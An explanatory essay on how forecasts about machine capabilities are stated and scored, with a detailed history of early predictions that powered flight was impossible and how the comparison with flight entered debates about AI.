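# Track Records of Forecasts about Machine Capabilities, from Flight to AI

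## How forecasts about machines are stated and scored

A forecast about machine capabilities is a claim about what machines will or will not be able to do, and usually about when. Scientists, engineers and journalists have published forecasts about flying machines, translation programs, chess computers and, since about 1950, machines with the general intelligence of a person. Many of the dates have passed and many of the machines exist, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened.

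Two popular sayings sum up what people think the comparison shows. One is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that has studied past AI forecasts, lists this among the common reasons for distrusting them. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the figure as thirty years, calls the saying Platt's Law, and mentions it alongside the joke that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. The other saying is that AI progress is always underestimated. Some evidence supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored well above what participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament had expected. But "always" is too strong, because Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated progress in computing power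 and the number of relevant publications.

The sayings describe opposite errors. An overestimate is a forecast that put a capability earlier, or at a higher level, than what happened, and an underestimate put it later or lower. Underestimating the *time* to human-level AI therefore means overestimating progress, which often causes confusion. Both sayings can still be true of some forecasts. People who talk about the twenty years have a distant final goal in mind, while people who talk about underestimates often mean next year's test scores. The way a record of forecasts fills up over time matters at least as much, for reasons that depend on what exactly each forecaster has committed to.

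### Four kinds of statement

"No machine will ever run a household" is an impossibility claim. One working machine would refute it, but nothing can confirm it, because such a machine could always be built later. Many impossibility claims are weaker because they are limited to known methods. These are harder to score, because a later machine refutes the claim only if it needed no methods beyond those known when the claim was made.

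A forecast with a deadline is simpler to score. Someone who says "by 1985" is wrong on 1 January 1986 if the machine has not appeared, and right if it appears at any time before then, even decades earlier. Other forecasts give an earliest date. "Not before 2100" is wrong as soon as the machine appears before that year, and until that happens nobody can show that it is wrong.

A median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, or, as Alexander puts it, a date as likely to be too early as too late. Forecasters often consider a wide range of dates possible, so if someone's median is 2040, the event's arrival in 2030 or 2055 does not prove that person wrong. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) is a question on a public forecasting site about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school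 students. At one point the users' median was June 2026, with a quarter of the probability before mid-March 2025 and another quarter after late June 2028. Medians can still be wrong as a group, because over many forecasts about half of the events should happen before their median dates and half after.

The remaining kind of forecast gives a probability by a date, such as "10% by 2030". Unless the probability is 0 or 100%, no single outcome can refute it. Probabilities and median dates can express the same belief, since a surveyor can name a year and ask for the chance, or name a chance and ask for the year. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put the first question to half of a large sample of AI researchers and the second to the other half. The researchers who were given a year and asked for the chance gave answers that implied later dates.

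Some forecasts are conditional. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish plain dated predictions from scenarios (if human-level AI is easy to copy and cheap to run, mass unemployment will follow) and plans (if someone carries out this project, it will produce an AI). A scenario or plan cannot be proven wrong unless its condition is met.

### What settles a forecast

Forecasters say a question resolves when a known outcome settles it. Whether an outcome resolves a question depends a good deal on the wording. If a company's private model earned a gold-level score at the Olympiad, that would resolve a question about "an AI" but not Metaculus's question about an open-source AI.

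Wording matters even more for the largest goals, two of which Grace and colleagues asked about. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help could do any task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. In the 2023 survey, the date for an even chance was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. Readers told that researchers expect human-level AI by a certain year need to know which question the researchers answered.

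Feasibility is also difficult to check. Grace and colleagues counted a narrower task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so a task can become feasible without anyone having built the system. Alexander, who graded a list of such milestones, admits it is "hard and subjective" to say when AI first managed something.

Benchmarks avoid much of this trouble. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and people can usually agree on whether a forecast of the top score at the end of a given year was correct. But leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND. A saturated benchmark no longer separates the best systems, because they all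 score close to the maximum. Also, a forecast can be correct about a system's test score without being correct about what the system can do at work.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Probabilities need a different kind of check from deadlines. One such check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance on a hundred occasions, it should happen on about eighty of them. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where there are many occasions to check. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 forecasts of rain with what fell. The forecasters had some ability to tell wet days from dry ones, since rain was more frequent when they gave it a higher chance. But they were overconfident, since it rained only about half the time when they put the chance at 80% or more.

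Calibration alone is a weak test. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and is of no use to anyone deciding about an umbrella. Brier's own measure also takes account of how far a forecaster can tell one occasion from another. For a yes-or-no event, write *f* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not". The Brier score is then

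(*f* − *o*)²

averaged over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so his numbers are twice as large and a constant 50% scores 0.5. Older papers sometimes follow him.)

The reason for squaring the gap is that it leaves no gain in saying something other than what one believes. Brier worried about forecasters who "hedge" or play the scoring system. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *p* but states *f*. The score to expect is

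*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is smallest, at zero, when *f* equals *p*, and the second does not depend on what the forecaster says. Someone who believes the chance is 30% and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 0% instead raises the expected score to 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he writes only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

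For example, in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and specialists in the subject gave it 8.6%. (Superforecaster is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's word for people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments.) The event happened, so *o* is 1. The superforecasters' score is 0.977², or about 0.95, and the specialists' is 0.914², or about 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If the systems had fallen short, the scores would have been about 0.0005 and 0.007, both nearly perfect.

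A single question is not enough to show that superforecasters do not understand AI. Events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries, and a perfectly calibrated person who gave 2.3% on each of 38 unrelated questions would have a 59% chance of seeing at least one of them come true. The comparison between the groups is also fragile. The superforecasters scored about 0.12 worse than the specialists on this question, but they would make up that difference over about seventeen others on which the groups gave the same two probabilities and the event did not happen. The result is still some evidence in the specialists' favor, because the outcome was nearly four times as probable on their view as on the superforecasters'. It justifies trusting the specialists slightly more and looking for more questions.

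According to Sarma and colleagues, one of the main weaknesses in forecasting general AI is the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration. Brier's colleagues could forecast rain every six hours, but nobody can build up a record that way on the arrival of human-level AI. Several questions about AI in one tournament are hardly separate trials, because one unexpectedly good generation of models can make the forecasts on all of them wrong at once.

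### Forecasts that are still open

An unresolved forecast can still turn out right or wrong, because neither the event nor the deadline has come. Leaving such forecasts out of the count distorts the record in a predictable direction.

The six forecasts in the table are invented. They all concern a machine that can run an ordinary household without help, which is assumed not to exist in 2026.

| Made in | Forecast | Verdict in 2026 | Verdict if machines reach the goal in 2030 |
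|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | by 1985 | wrong (overestimate) | wrong (overestimate) |
| 1975 | by 2000 | wrong (overestimate) | wrong (overestimate) |
| 1995 | by 2020 | wrong (overestimate) | wrong (overestimate) |
| 1995 | by 2050 | open | right |
| 1970 | not before 2100 | open | wrong (underestimate) |
| 1960 | never | open | wrong (underestimate) |

A historian who checks six forecasts about household robots in 2026 finds that three are settled, all of them overestimates, and may well conclude that people always expect such robots too soon. Four years later the robots have arrived, and the same six forecasts yield three overestimates, two underestimates and a success. An underestimate names a date later than the arrival, so none can be counted until the robots arrive. HLMI has not arrived, so its record cannot yet include any underestimates. Anyone can already test whether forecasters name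 the same distance whatever year it is, as the saying about the twenty years claims. The saying also claims that their dates are always too early, but the record of an unreached goal was bound to support that.

Looking only at goals that machines have already reached biases the record the other way, towards forecasts that underestimated machines. Suppose a forecaster gives 2035 as the median date for each of ten goals, and in 2026 somebody lists the ones that machines have achieved. Every goal on that list came at least nine years before its median, however good the forecaster was, because the list leaves out the goals that will be reached in 2040 or 2060. A list of achievements can also include overestimates, where a machine reached the goal decades after the promised date.

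*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes this effect in Metaculus data. Technical breakthroughs, unlike elections, have no fixed date. When a breakthrough comes early, its question closes early, and the people who expected it soon get good scores right away. The questions on which they expected a breakthrough too soon stay open and don't yet count against them. The Olympiad result may be an example. Forecasters were estimating the year in which AI would win gold, and a question of that form can close in 2025 only if AI has won gold by then.

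Scoring every question that had to be settled by a certain day, whatever its outcome, removes this bias but leaves less data. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), another study of Metaculus, excluded 35 events to remove the bias. This correction is often impossible for older forecasts because nobody wrote down the cautious ones. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, points out that "AI by this date" looks like a prediction to a collector, whereas "no AI by this date" does not. Its example is a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test (pass for a person in conversation) by 2029. One collection of AI forecasts included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's.

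Surveys record cautious forecasts as well as bold ones. According to AI Impacts, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked people in 1972 when they expected human-level AI. Fewer than a third said by 1992, almost a third said 2022, and the rest said later. Someone checking the replies for failed deadlines in 1993 would have found only those from the first group and missed the more cautious majority.

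## Predictions that heavier-than-air machines would not fly

Because aeroplanes now exist, a record of forecasts about them can include underestimates, which a record of forecasts about an unreached goal cannot. On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four flights in a powered machine, each with one brother aboard. The longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. In the fifteen years before, several eminent people had written that no such machine would fly, or that none would fly without some new discovery, and a few had given reasons detailed enough to check.

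### The sceptics and their reasons

In *The Problem of a Flying Machine* (Popular Science Monthly, 1888), the geologist Joseph Le Conte argued that a true flying machine was "physically impossible". He observed that no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds. He thought an animal's body was a far better flying machine than anything engineers could hope to build, so the limit for machines could not be higher. But an engine, its fuel and a man to work it would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds. His premise about engineers proved false, because petrol engines soon delivered more power per pound than muscle. The 50-pound limit was also doubtful. In 1971 a student in Texas found the bones of *Quetzalcoatlus*, a flying reptile that most estimates put at several times that weight.

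Lord Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the day, gave no reasons for his doubts. Major Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who flew balloons and man-lifting kites, had written to him while trying to rebuild the Aeronautical Society, which had shrunk to three members according to the University of Houston's *Baden Baden-Powell*. Kelvin declined to join in a reply that the Czech quotation page *Lord Kelvin citáty* dates to 8 December 1896. In the wording that Quotewise takes from Wikiquote, he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", which expresses disbelief but does not claim that flight was impossible. GreenBiz's *Quote for Sept. 22, 2010* (2010) attributes a blunter line to him, "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", with the year 1895 but no source. Mr. Miskatonic, a forum contributor who went through the flight quotations in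 *The Wright Flyer*, found a source only for the letter. Kelvin went further in a 1902 interview with an American newspaper, denying that balloons or aeroplanes would ever be a practical success.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb, who wrote more on the subject than the other skeptics, published *Is the Airship Coming?* in McClure's Magazine in September 1901. He compared flight to squaring the circle, another thing people had wanted for centuries, and argued that the great inventions of the nineteenth century had come where nobody was looking for them. He also argued on mechanical grounds that large flying machines are at a disadvantage against small ones. He wrote that carrying even one man would take "some new metal or some new force". Without either, he expected the first successful flyer to be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and to lift nothing heavier than an insect.

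Newcomb returned to the subject in the Independent on 22 October 1903, and he hedged more than people now remember. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* gives the passages with page numbers. He thought it "quite likely" that people in the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry them between continents faster than a bird. He asked whether flight might be a problem people can never solve, but added that past experience did not make this conclusion necessary. His firmest statement is in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science* (1906), where he wrote that it was as good as demonstrated that "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could not make a practical machine for long flights. By then the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing, though few people had heard of the flight and even fewer believed it had happened.

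People most often quote Newcomb as saying that flight by machines heavier than air is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History found no primary source for this line, only later books that repeat it. Newcomb's documented claim is narrower, since it covers only flight by known means. The Wrights' machine still refuted it, because they built it with spruce, cotton cloth, steel wire and a petrol engine, all of which were already known.

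In the North American Review in December 1901, George Melville, chief engineer of the US Navy, called confident prophecies of success in flight "wholly unwarranted, if not absurd". Later accounts similarly misquote him as describing flying machines themselves, which makes him sound harsher. He was criticizing the forecasters, who could have been overconfident even though flight was later achieved.

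The best-known prediction appeared in the New York Times on 9 October 1903, two days after a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. The editorial writer reasoned that if evolution needs a thousand years to make a flyer of a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand for a bird with none, then mathematicians and mechanics might build a flying machine in one to ten million years (quoted in Funnell 2025, *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years*). The writer gave no reason why engineers should be a thousand times slower than evolution, and the figures for birds were also guesses; the real process took millions of years. The tone is mocking and the arithmetic is probably a joke, so the editorial is poor evidence of what anyone at the paper believed about dates. On the day it appeared, Orville Wright noted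 in his diary that he and his brother had started to assemble their machine. Their flight 69 days later refuted the prediction, if it is read literally.

### Newcomb's scaling argument

Newcomb's mechanical argument begins from a true law, and many readers found it convincing. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper report of his Independent article, describes his example of an inventor who makes a flying machine small enough for a matchbox and able to carry a button. The inventor then builds another to the same design, with every part twice as long, broad and thick. The new machine weighs eight times as much, since weight goes with volume, but its wings have only four times the area. Newcomb said that it might carry two or three buttons but not more than four, because the total weight of machine and buttons could only quadruple. After enough doublings the machine could not lift itself, and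 he doubted that any size would carry a person.

This is the square-cube law, and engineers still use it. The mistake is in the step from four times the wing area to four times the total weight. The lift of a wing depends on speed as well as area. For a wing of a given shape, at a given angle to the air,

lift = *k* × area × speed²,

where *k* is a constant that includes the density of the air. In level flight the lift equals the weight. If the machine and its load both become eight times heavier and the area grows four times, speed² must double, so the machine has to fly √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. Newcomb had silently kept the speed fixed.

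Flying faster takes more power, because the power needed to overcome drag is drag multiplied by speed. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, a machine eight times heavier has eight times the drag. At 1.41 times the speed, it therefore needs about 11.3 times the power (8 × 1.41).

The table follows the matchbox machine through three doublings. It assumes that the first machine weighs a quarter as much as its button. (Newcomb's own figures need something of the kind. If the machine weighed more than half a button, the doubled version could not carry two buttons at the old speed.)

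| Length | Weight of machine, in buttons | Load at the original speed | Speed needed to carry a load scaled up with the machine | That load, in buttons | Power needed | Power per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.41 | 8 | 11.3 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 64 | 128 | 2 |
| 8 | 128 | cannot lift itself | 2.83 | 512 | 1,448 | 2.83 |

At a fixed speed Newcomb is right, and the machine can no longer fly by the third doubling of its length. If the speed can rise, every machine in the table can fly with a good enough engine. The last column shows that each doubling of length requires 41% more power per pound of machine. This makes large machines harder to build, but it doesn't set a size at which they become impossible.

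Scaling up from a model to a piloted aircraft also required only a modest increase in power per pound. In 1896 Langley flew a model weighing about 25 pounds, and the Wrights' machine with its pilot weighed about 750 pounds, thirty times as much. The power needed per pound grows as the sixth root of the weight, and the sixth root of thirty is about 1.76. An enlarged copy of Langley's model would therefore have needed an engine 76% more powerful for its weight, which was a demanding engineering problem but did not require a new force of nature.

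### The premises that failed

In the McClure's article, Newcomb reasoned that doubling a steam engine in every dimension, at the same pressure, would give more than four times the power but less than eight. The engine would weigh eight times as much, so it would give less power per pound. A flying machine doubled in the same way needs 11.3 times the power, so the enlarged engine falls short by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.8 at each doubling. This argument is better than the one about buttons, but builders could add cylinders instead of enlarging each part. Four small cylinders weigh four times as much as one and give four times the power. Builders also didn't have to use steam. By 1903 Charles Manly, Langley's assistant, had a petrol engine that gave 52 horsepower and weighed about 200 pounds with its cooling water. The Wrights flew with about 12 horsepower.

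Newcomb also had a fair point about structure. When every dimension of a frame doubles, its weight grows eightfold but the cross-section of its struts only fourfold, so the stress in each strut doubles. Again, this problem applies to exact scaled-up copies. Newcomb pictured the wing as a solid metal sheet 20 meters square, or 400 square meters in area, and a millimeter thick, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton. The Wrights' two wings had a total area of about 47 square meters. They were made of cloth over wooden ribs and braced against each other by struts and wire, like the sides of a bridge. The whole machine weighed little more than a quarter of a ton.

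Newcomb's objection about landing depended on a wrong idea of speed. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* quotes his description of a man who darts through the air at "several hundred feet per second" and cannot stop, because his speed alone holds him up. The Wrights flew at an airspeed of about 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second. At 300 feet per second, a machine of the same weight would have had about 46 times as much kinetic energy. Newcomb saw that the pilot could tilt the wings up more steeply, but objected that this would increase the resistance, which is what a pilot wants when landing. The pilot raises the nose close to the ground, the wings keep lifting as the machine slows, and it touches down at a speed the frame can withstand. Newcomb had also written in 1901 that a flying machine would drop like a wounded bird if its engine stopped, although people had been flying without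 engines for years by then.

### What people knew by 1901, and what the Wrights added

By 1810 Sir George Cayley, an English baronet, had worked out that a flying machine should have fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion. In 1853 one of his gliders carried a man across a small valley. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about two thousand glides in the 1890s before a crash killed him in August 1896. In May of that year Langley's steam-driven model flew more than half a mile over the Potomac with nobody aboard, and another flew farther in November. Five years later, Newcomb wrote that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect, although a 25-pound model had already flown about thirty miles from his home in Washington.

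The general public had more excuse for doubting that heavier-than-air machines would fly. Fisher, in *The Art of Flying*, thought that most people first heard of the British glider pilot Percy Pilcher's experiments when newspapers announced his death in 1899.

People who did follow the experiments thought the remaining difficulty was balance and control. In August 1893 the engineer Octave Chanute, in his article series *Aeroplanes*, praised Lilienthal for working on equilibrium in flight, which he called the most difficult and perhaps the most important of the problems. Wilbur Wright made the same point to an audience of engineers in Chicago in September 1901, the month of Newcomb's article in McClure's. His lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, treated wings and engines as more or less solved, and gave as proof an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself off the ground but failed because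 its operators could not balance and steer it. Once someone works out this one feature, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". Newcomb's two articles discuss lift, weight, engines, cost and landing at length, and the McClure's article mentions the need for control only when it praises the quick response of muscle.

The Wrights therefore worked on control first. They twisted the wings to keep the machine level from side to side, and later linked the twisting to a movable rudder. They learned to use the controls by flying gliders, making more than 700 glides in 1902 alone. When their 1901 glider gave much less lift than they had expected from published tables, they built a wind tunnel and measured small model wings. They left the engine until last, and it did not have to be very good.

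Even so, Wilbur made a bad forecast himself. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, he said that in 1901 he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, and that the experience had put him off prediction. People now cite the remark to argue that breakthroughs come without warning, but it has weaknesses as evidence. Nobody is known to have written it down at the time, Wilbur reported it seven years later as a joke at his own expense, and other versions replace fifty years with "not within our lifetime" or a thousand years. If he said it at all, he said it in August, on the way home from a disappointing season, and in September he told the Chicago engineers that a single problem remained. Someone can believe that a problem is the last one and still expect it to take fifty years. The remark supports a narrower conclusion, that Wilbur could not predict when the problem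 would be solved, even though he was among the best-informed people in the world and the solution was two years away.

### Promises of flight that came too early

Optimists had been wrong for much longer. In 1843 William Henson, an English lace manufacturer, and his partners tried to raise money for an Aerial Transit Company. They had a patent for a steam-driven monoplane with a 150-foot wingspan, and prints showing it over London and the Pyramids. Parliament heard a bill to set up the company. Henson's large model could not sustain flight, and he emigrated to America. The first scheduled passenger service by aeroplane began in Florida in 1914, about seventy years after his proposal.

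The 8,000-pound machine in Wilbur's lecture belonged to Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, who spent a fortune on it. It ran along a track with upper guard rails to stop it from rising too far. In a trial in 1894 (Wilbur gives 1893), it lifted hard enough to break a rail, and Maxim shut off the steam. The trial was strong evidence against the sceptics because it showed that enough power would raise almost anything. However, Maxim could not have flown the machine anywhere.

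Langley is the hardest case to classify. He was right that known materials and engines could carry a man, and in 1898 the War Department gave him $50,000 to build a machine that would. His full-size machine, largely a scaled-up version of his successful models, fell into the river on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. He blamed the launching gear. Many engineers have since blamed a frame too weak for its size, and if they are right, this is the only machine in this history that the square-cube law helped bring down. Manly, who was aboard both times, had also never practised on a glider. The layout itself could fly, as a French aviator showed in August 1907 by flying nearly 500 feet in a machine of essentially the same design. After the December failure, and one week before the Wrights flew, the New York Times advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money, in an editorial that Futility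 Closet's *Pie in the Sky* reprints.

Forecasts of how useful aeroplanes would be mostly erred by underestimating them. George Sutherland, in *Twentieth Century Inventions* (1901), wrote that anyone with solid ground to travel on would be foolish to spend power on lifting himself and his goods into the air. Newcomb could hardly imagine that travelling from Boston to New York by air would be faster or cheaper than by rail, and thought that even a machine made possible by a new metal would carry only its owner. The Wrights took up a passenger in May 1908. They too expected the aeroplane to be useful mainly for war, mail and reaching remote places, and did not think it would revolutionize transport. The sceptics have been more accurate about cost, since most freight still goes by land and sea.

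Baden-Powell made one of the more successful guesses. The University of Houston credits him with "a prescience worthy of Nostradamus" for asking what Londoners would say to a hostile craft with dynamite hovering over St Paul's, some forty years before the German air raids. But he wrote "aerostat", which means a balloon or airship, so his question better fits the Zeppelin raids of the First World War, which came sooner and did much less damage than the later bombing.

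*They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of how Americans received the news from Kitty Hawk, says that people dismissed the reports partly because scientists of Newcomb's standing had already explained why they could not be true. *The Limits of Flight* (The Dominion, October 1908) contrasted the public's belief in great practical progress with the doubts in Newcomb's latest article. Two years after his death, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) compared Newcomb's "demonstration" with Atwood's flight by way of Chicago, in a machine that had needed no new force or material.

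### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used these cases to divide mistaken denials into two kinds. A failure of nerve occurs when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. A failure of imagination occurs when the vital facts have not been discovered yet and the forecaster does not allow for the possibility that they exist. As an example of the second kind, Clarke cited the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, though within thirty years astronomers were determining it from their light.

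Clarke treats Newcomb's prediction as a failure of nerve, which seems right on whether flight was possible. The facts about wings, engines and gliding were in print, and Newcomb left plenty of room for undiscovered facts, since he opened his McClure's article with the control of gravity. The label fits less well on when flight would come. Nobody in 1901 had a reliable way to balance and steer a powered machine, and a reader with more nerve still could not have known when someone would find one.

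Clarke also stated what is now called his first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. The sceptics fit the description. Kelvin was 72 when he wrote his letter, Newcomb 66 at the time of the McClure's article, Le Conte 65 and Melville 60. Langley, who said flight was possible, was 69 in the year his machine failed.

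But much of the law's appeal comes from how such claims get settled. Events can show that something is possible but not that it is impossible, so the settled claims fit the law whatever the age of the scientists. Correct claims of impossibility are easy to forget. Newcomb's article in McClure's ridicules a publicly funded expedition to Texas that tried to make rain by setting off dynamite. Newcomb, who was elderly and distinguished, correctly said that it was absurd to expect rain from this.

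### What a handful of remembered cases can prove

Newcomb, a first-rate scientist, published a quantitative argument against heavier-than-air machines less than two months before one flew. The argument failed because of a premise he never stated. This one case is enough to show that an expert's "impossible" is not a reason to rule out a machine without checking what the claim assumes.

These cases cannot show how often experts make this mistake. People remember Kelvin and Newcomb because the Wrights succeeded so soon afterwards, and a famous person quickly proved wrong makes a good story. Few remember Fijnje, a retired Dutch engineer whose survey of the field appeared in English in 1894. His translator reported that his conclusions were "entirely in the direction of the early successful solution" of mechanical flight. He was right, so he does not appear in lists of foolish predictions.

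A rough count shows that a sceptic's record depends heavily on the question asked. Suppose that on 1 January of every year from 1843, when Henson's company was looking for investors, to 1903, someone asked whether a person would make a controlled flight in a powered aeroplane within ten years. A sceptic who always answered "no" would have been right 51 times and wrong 10 times. If each "no" meant a probability of zero, the sceptic's Brier score would be 0.16, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50% and far better than the 0.84 for always being certain of success. An earlier starting year would improve the sceptic's score further. All ten wrong answers come from 1894 onwards, when Lilienthal was already gliding and Maxim's machine was about to leave its rails. A sceptic who responded to that evidence by moving from 0% to 50% for those last ten years would have scored 0.04.

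## The argument that machines need not copy biological mechanisms

Le Conte took the heaviest flying animal as a guide to the heaviest possible flying machine, and the Wrights refuted him with the help of a petrol engine, which no bird has. People make similar inferences about AI. A computer has no neurons, no body and no feelings, they say, so it will never translate a novel or hold a conversation. The usual reply is that aeroplanes have no feathers. Spelled out, the reply is a short argument:

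1. A capability is a matter of what a system achieves, whatever goes on inside it.
2. More than one mechanism can achieve the same thing.
3. So the lack of the biological mechanism does not show that the capability is lacking too.

The second premise could mean that every capability has several possible mechanisms, or only that many do. Nobody knows the stronger claim to be true, and a person who thinks that conversation requires a brain will reject it. Flight and arithmetic are enough to establish the weaker claim, but it supports only the modest conclusion that someone who points to a missing mechanism still has to show that the particular capability needs it.

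The argument also concerns only what is possible. That somebody will find a non-biological route is a stronger claim, and that somebody will find it soon is stronger still. For any date,

P(machine by that date) = P(a route exists) × P(someone finds it by then, if it exists).

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 40% chance that a machine without neurons could ever translate novels well, and a 25% chance that engineers would build one within twenty years if it is possible. The sceptic's forecast of success within twenty years is therefore 10%. If the argument, with any other support it needs, fully convinces the sceptic that such a machine is possible, the forecast rises to 25%. That is a large change, but the sceptic should still think success within twenty years is unlikely.

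### How the comparison with flight entered AI

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He asked whether a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this a very strong objection to his test, since such a machine could fail it, but answered that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. He also thought it a superstition to attach importance to computers and nerves both being electrical, since Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical general-purpose computer in the nineteenth century.

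Other writers drew opposite lessons from birds about whether engineers should start by studying nature. An article in Creative Computing (1977), adapted from a well-known AI anthology, argued that people had come to understand the natural laws that keep a bird in the air, and might likewise come to understand the brain and then duplicate its abilities in a computer. Maurice Wilkes, who had built one of the first stored-program computers, said in *Computers Then and Now* (1967) that engineers who looked to animals for inspiration had usually been misled, and gave flapping wings as his example. He therefore expected to see, "before very long", assembly lines with rows of computer-controlled handling machines that looked more like machine tools than like fingers and thumbs. Most factory robots since then have fitted the description, though "before very long" is too vague to score. But in the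 same lecture he based his hopes for image recognition on machines that do many operations at once, which is closer to how a brain works than the computers of his day were.

The AI researchers Hayes and Ford thought that imitating people had become a bad goal for their field, and their paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) gives the most detailed version of the comparison with flight. For centuries birds were the main examples of flight, so it made sense to copy their beaks, feathers and flapping, if only to learn which of them mattered. In their account, progress came when engineers split flight into separate problems, such as lift, lateral stability and the ratio of power to weight, and solved each by any means available. Aeroplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch, and concluded that no aircraft would pass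 a Turing test for flight.

Their doubt about the branch was also a forecast, and it was reasonable. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight*, even a stork can settle on a branch in full leaf on a gusty day, and birds seem to do this by sensing the airflow over their wings from moment to moment. In 2022 Raphael Zufferey and colleagues reported that a 700-gram flying robot had perched on a branch by itself. Whether the robot counts as an aeroplane is debatable, and it is a poor example of engineers doing better by ignoring birds because it had flapping wings and a claw.

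Hayes and Ford also argued that an imitation test registers only complete success, because a player who seems wrong in 10% of what he says will almost always lose. Anyone who checked forecasts against this test alone would see decades of failure while the machines were getting better. To pass, a machine also has to hide whatever it does better than people. One winner of a yearly Turing-test contest sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human typing speed.

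The comparison soon became standard. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig remark in the first chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that could fool pigeons. Ford and Hayes repeated their case for general readers in *On Computational Wings* (1998). But five years later, Science News' *Mind-Expanding Machines* called Ford's position controversial among AI researchers.

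Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010) is a parody in which learned birds define true flight as powered, feathered locomotion with flapping wings, and dismiss bats and insects as merely flight-like. Defining a capability by its biological mechanism, as the birds do, guarantees that no machine will qualify, but it doesn't help predict what machines will be able to do.

### What the Wrights took from birds

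The textbook version oversimplifies the history. Lilienthal studied the curved wings of storks before he built his gliders, and he titled his 1889 book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. Hayes and Ford wrote that the airfoil, the curved cross-section that gives a wing its lift, "was not discovered in nature", but this is hard to reconcile with Lilienthal's work.

The evidence conflicts on whether the Wrights learned from birds. In May 1900 Wilbur wrote to Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers balanced their own machines by twisting the wings. In 1941 Orville wrote that he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, which you notice only once you know what to look for. Wilbur's letter is better evidence because he wrote it at the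 time, but it does not prove that the buzzards gave him the idea.

The Wrights copied birds only in part. They used curved wings that twisted, as birds do, but got their thrust from propellers. This history doesn't support a rule that engineers should ignore nature. A living example shows that something is possible and can suggest what to try, and engineers can drop the parts that turn out not to matter.

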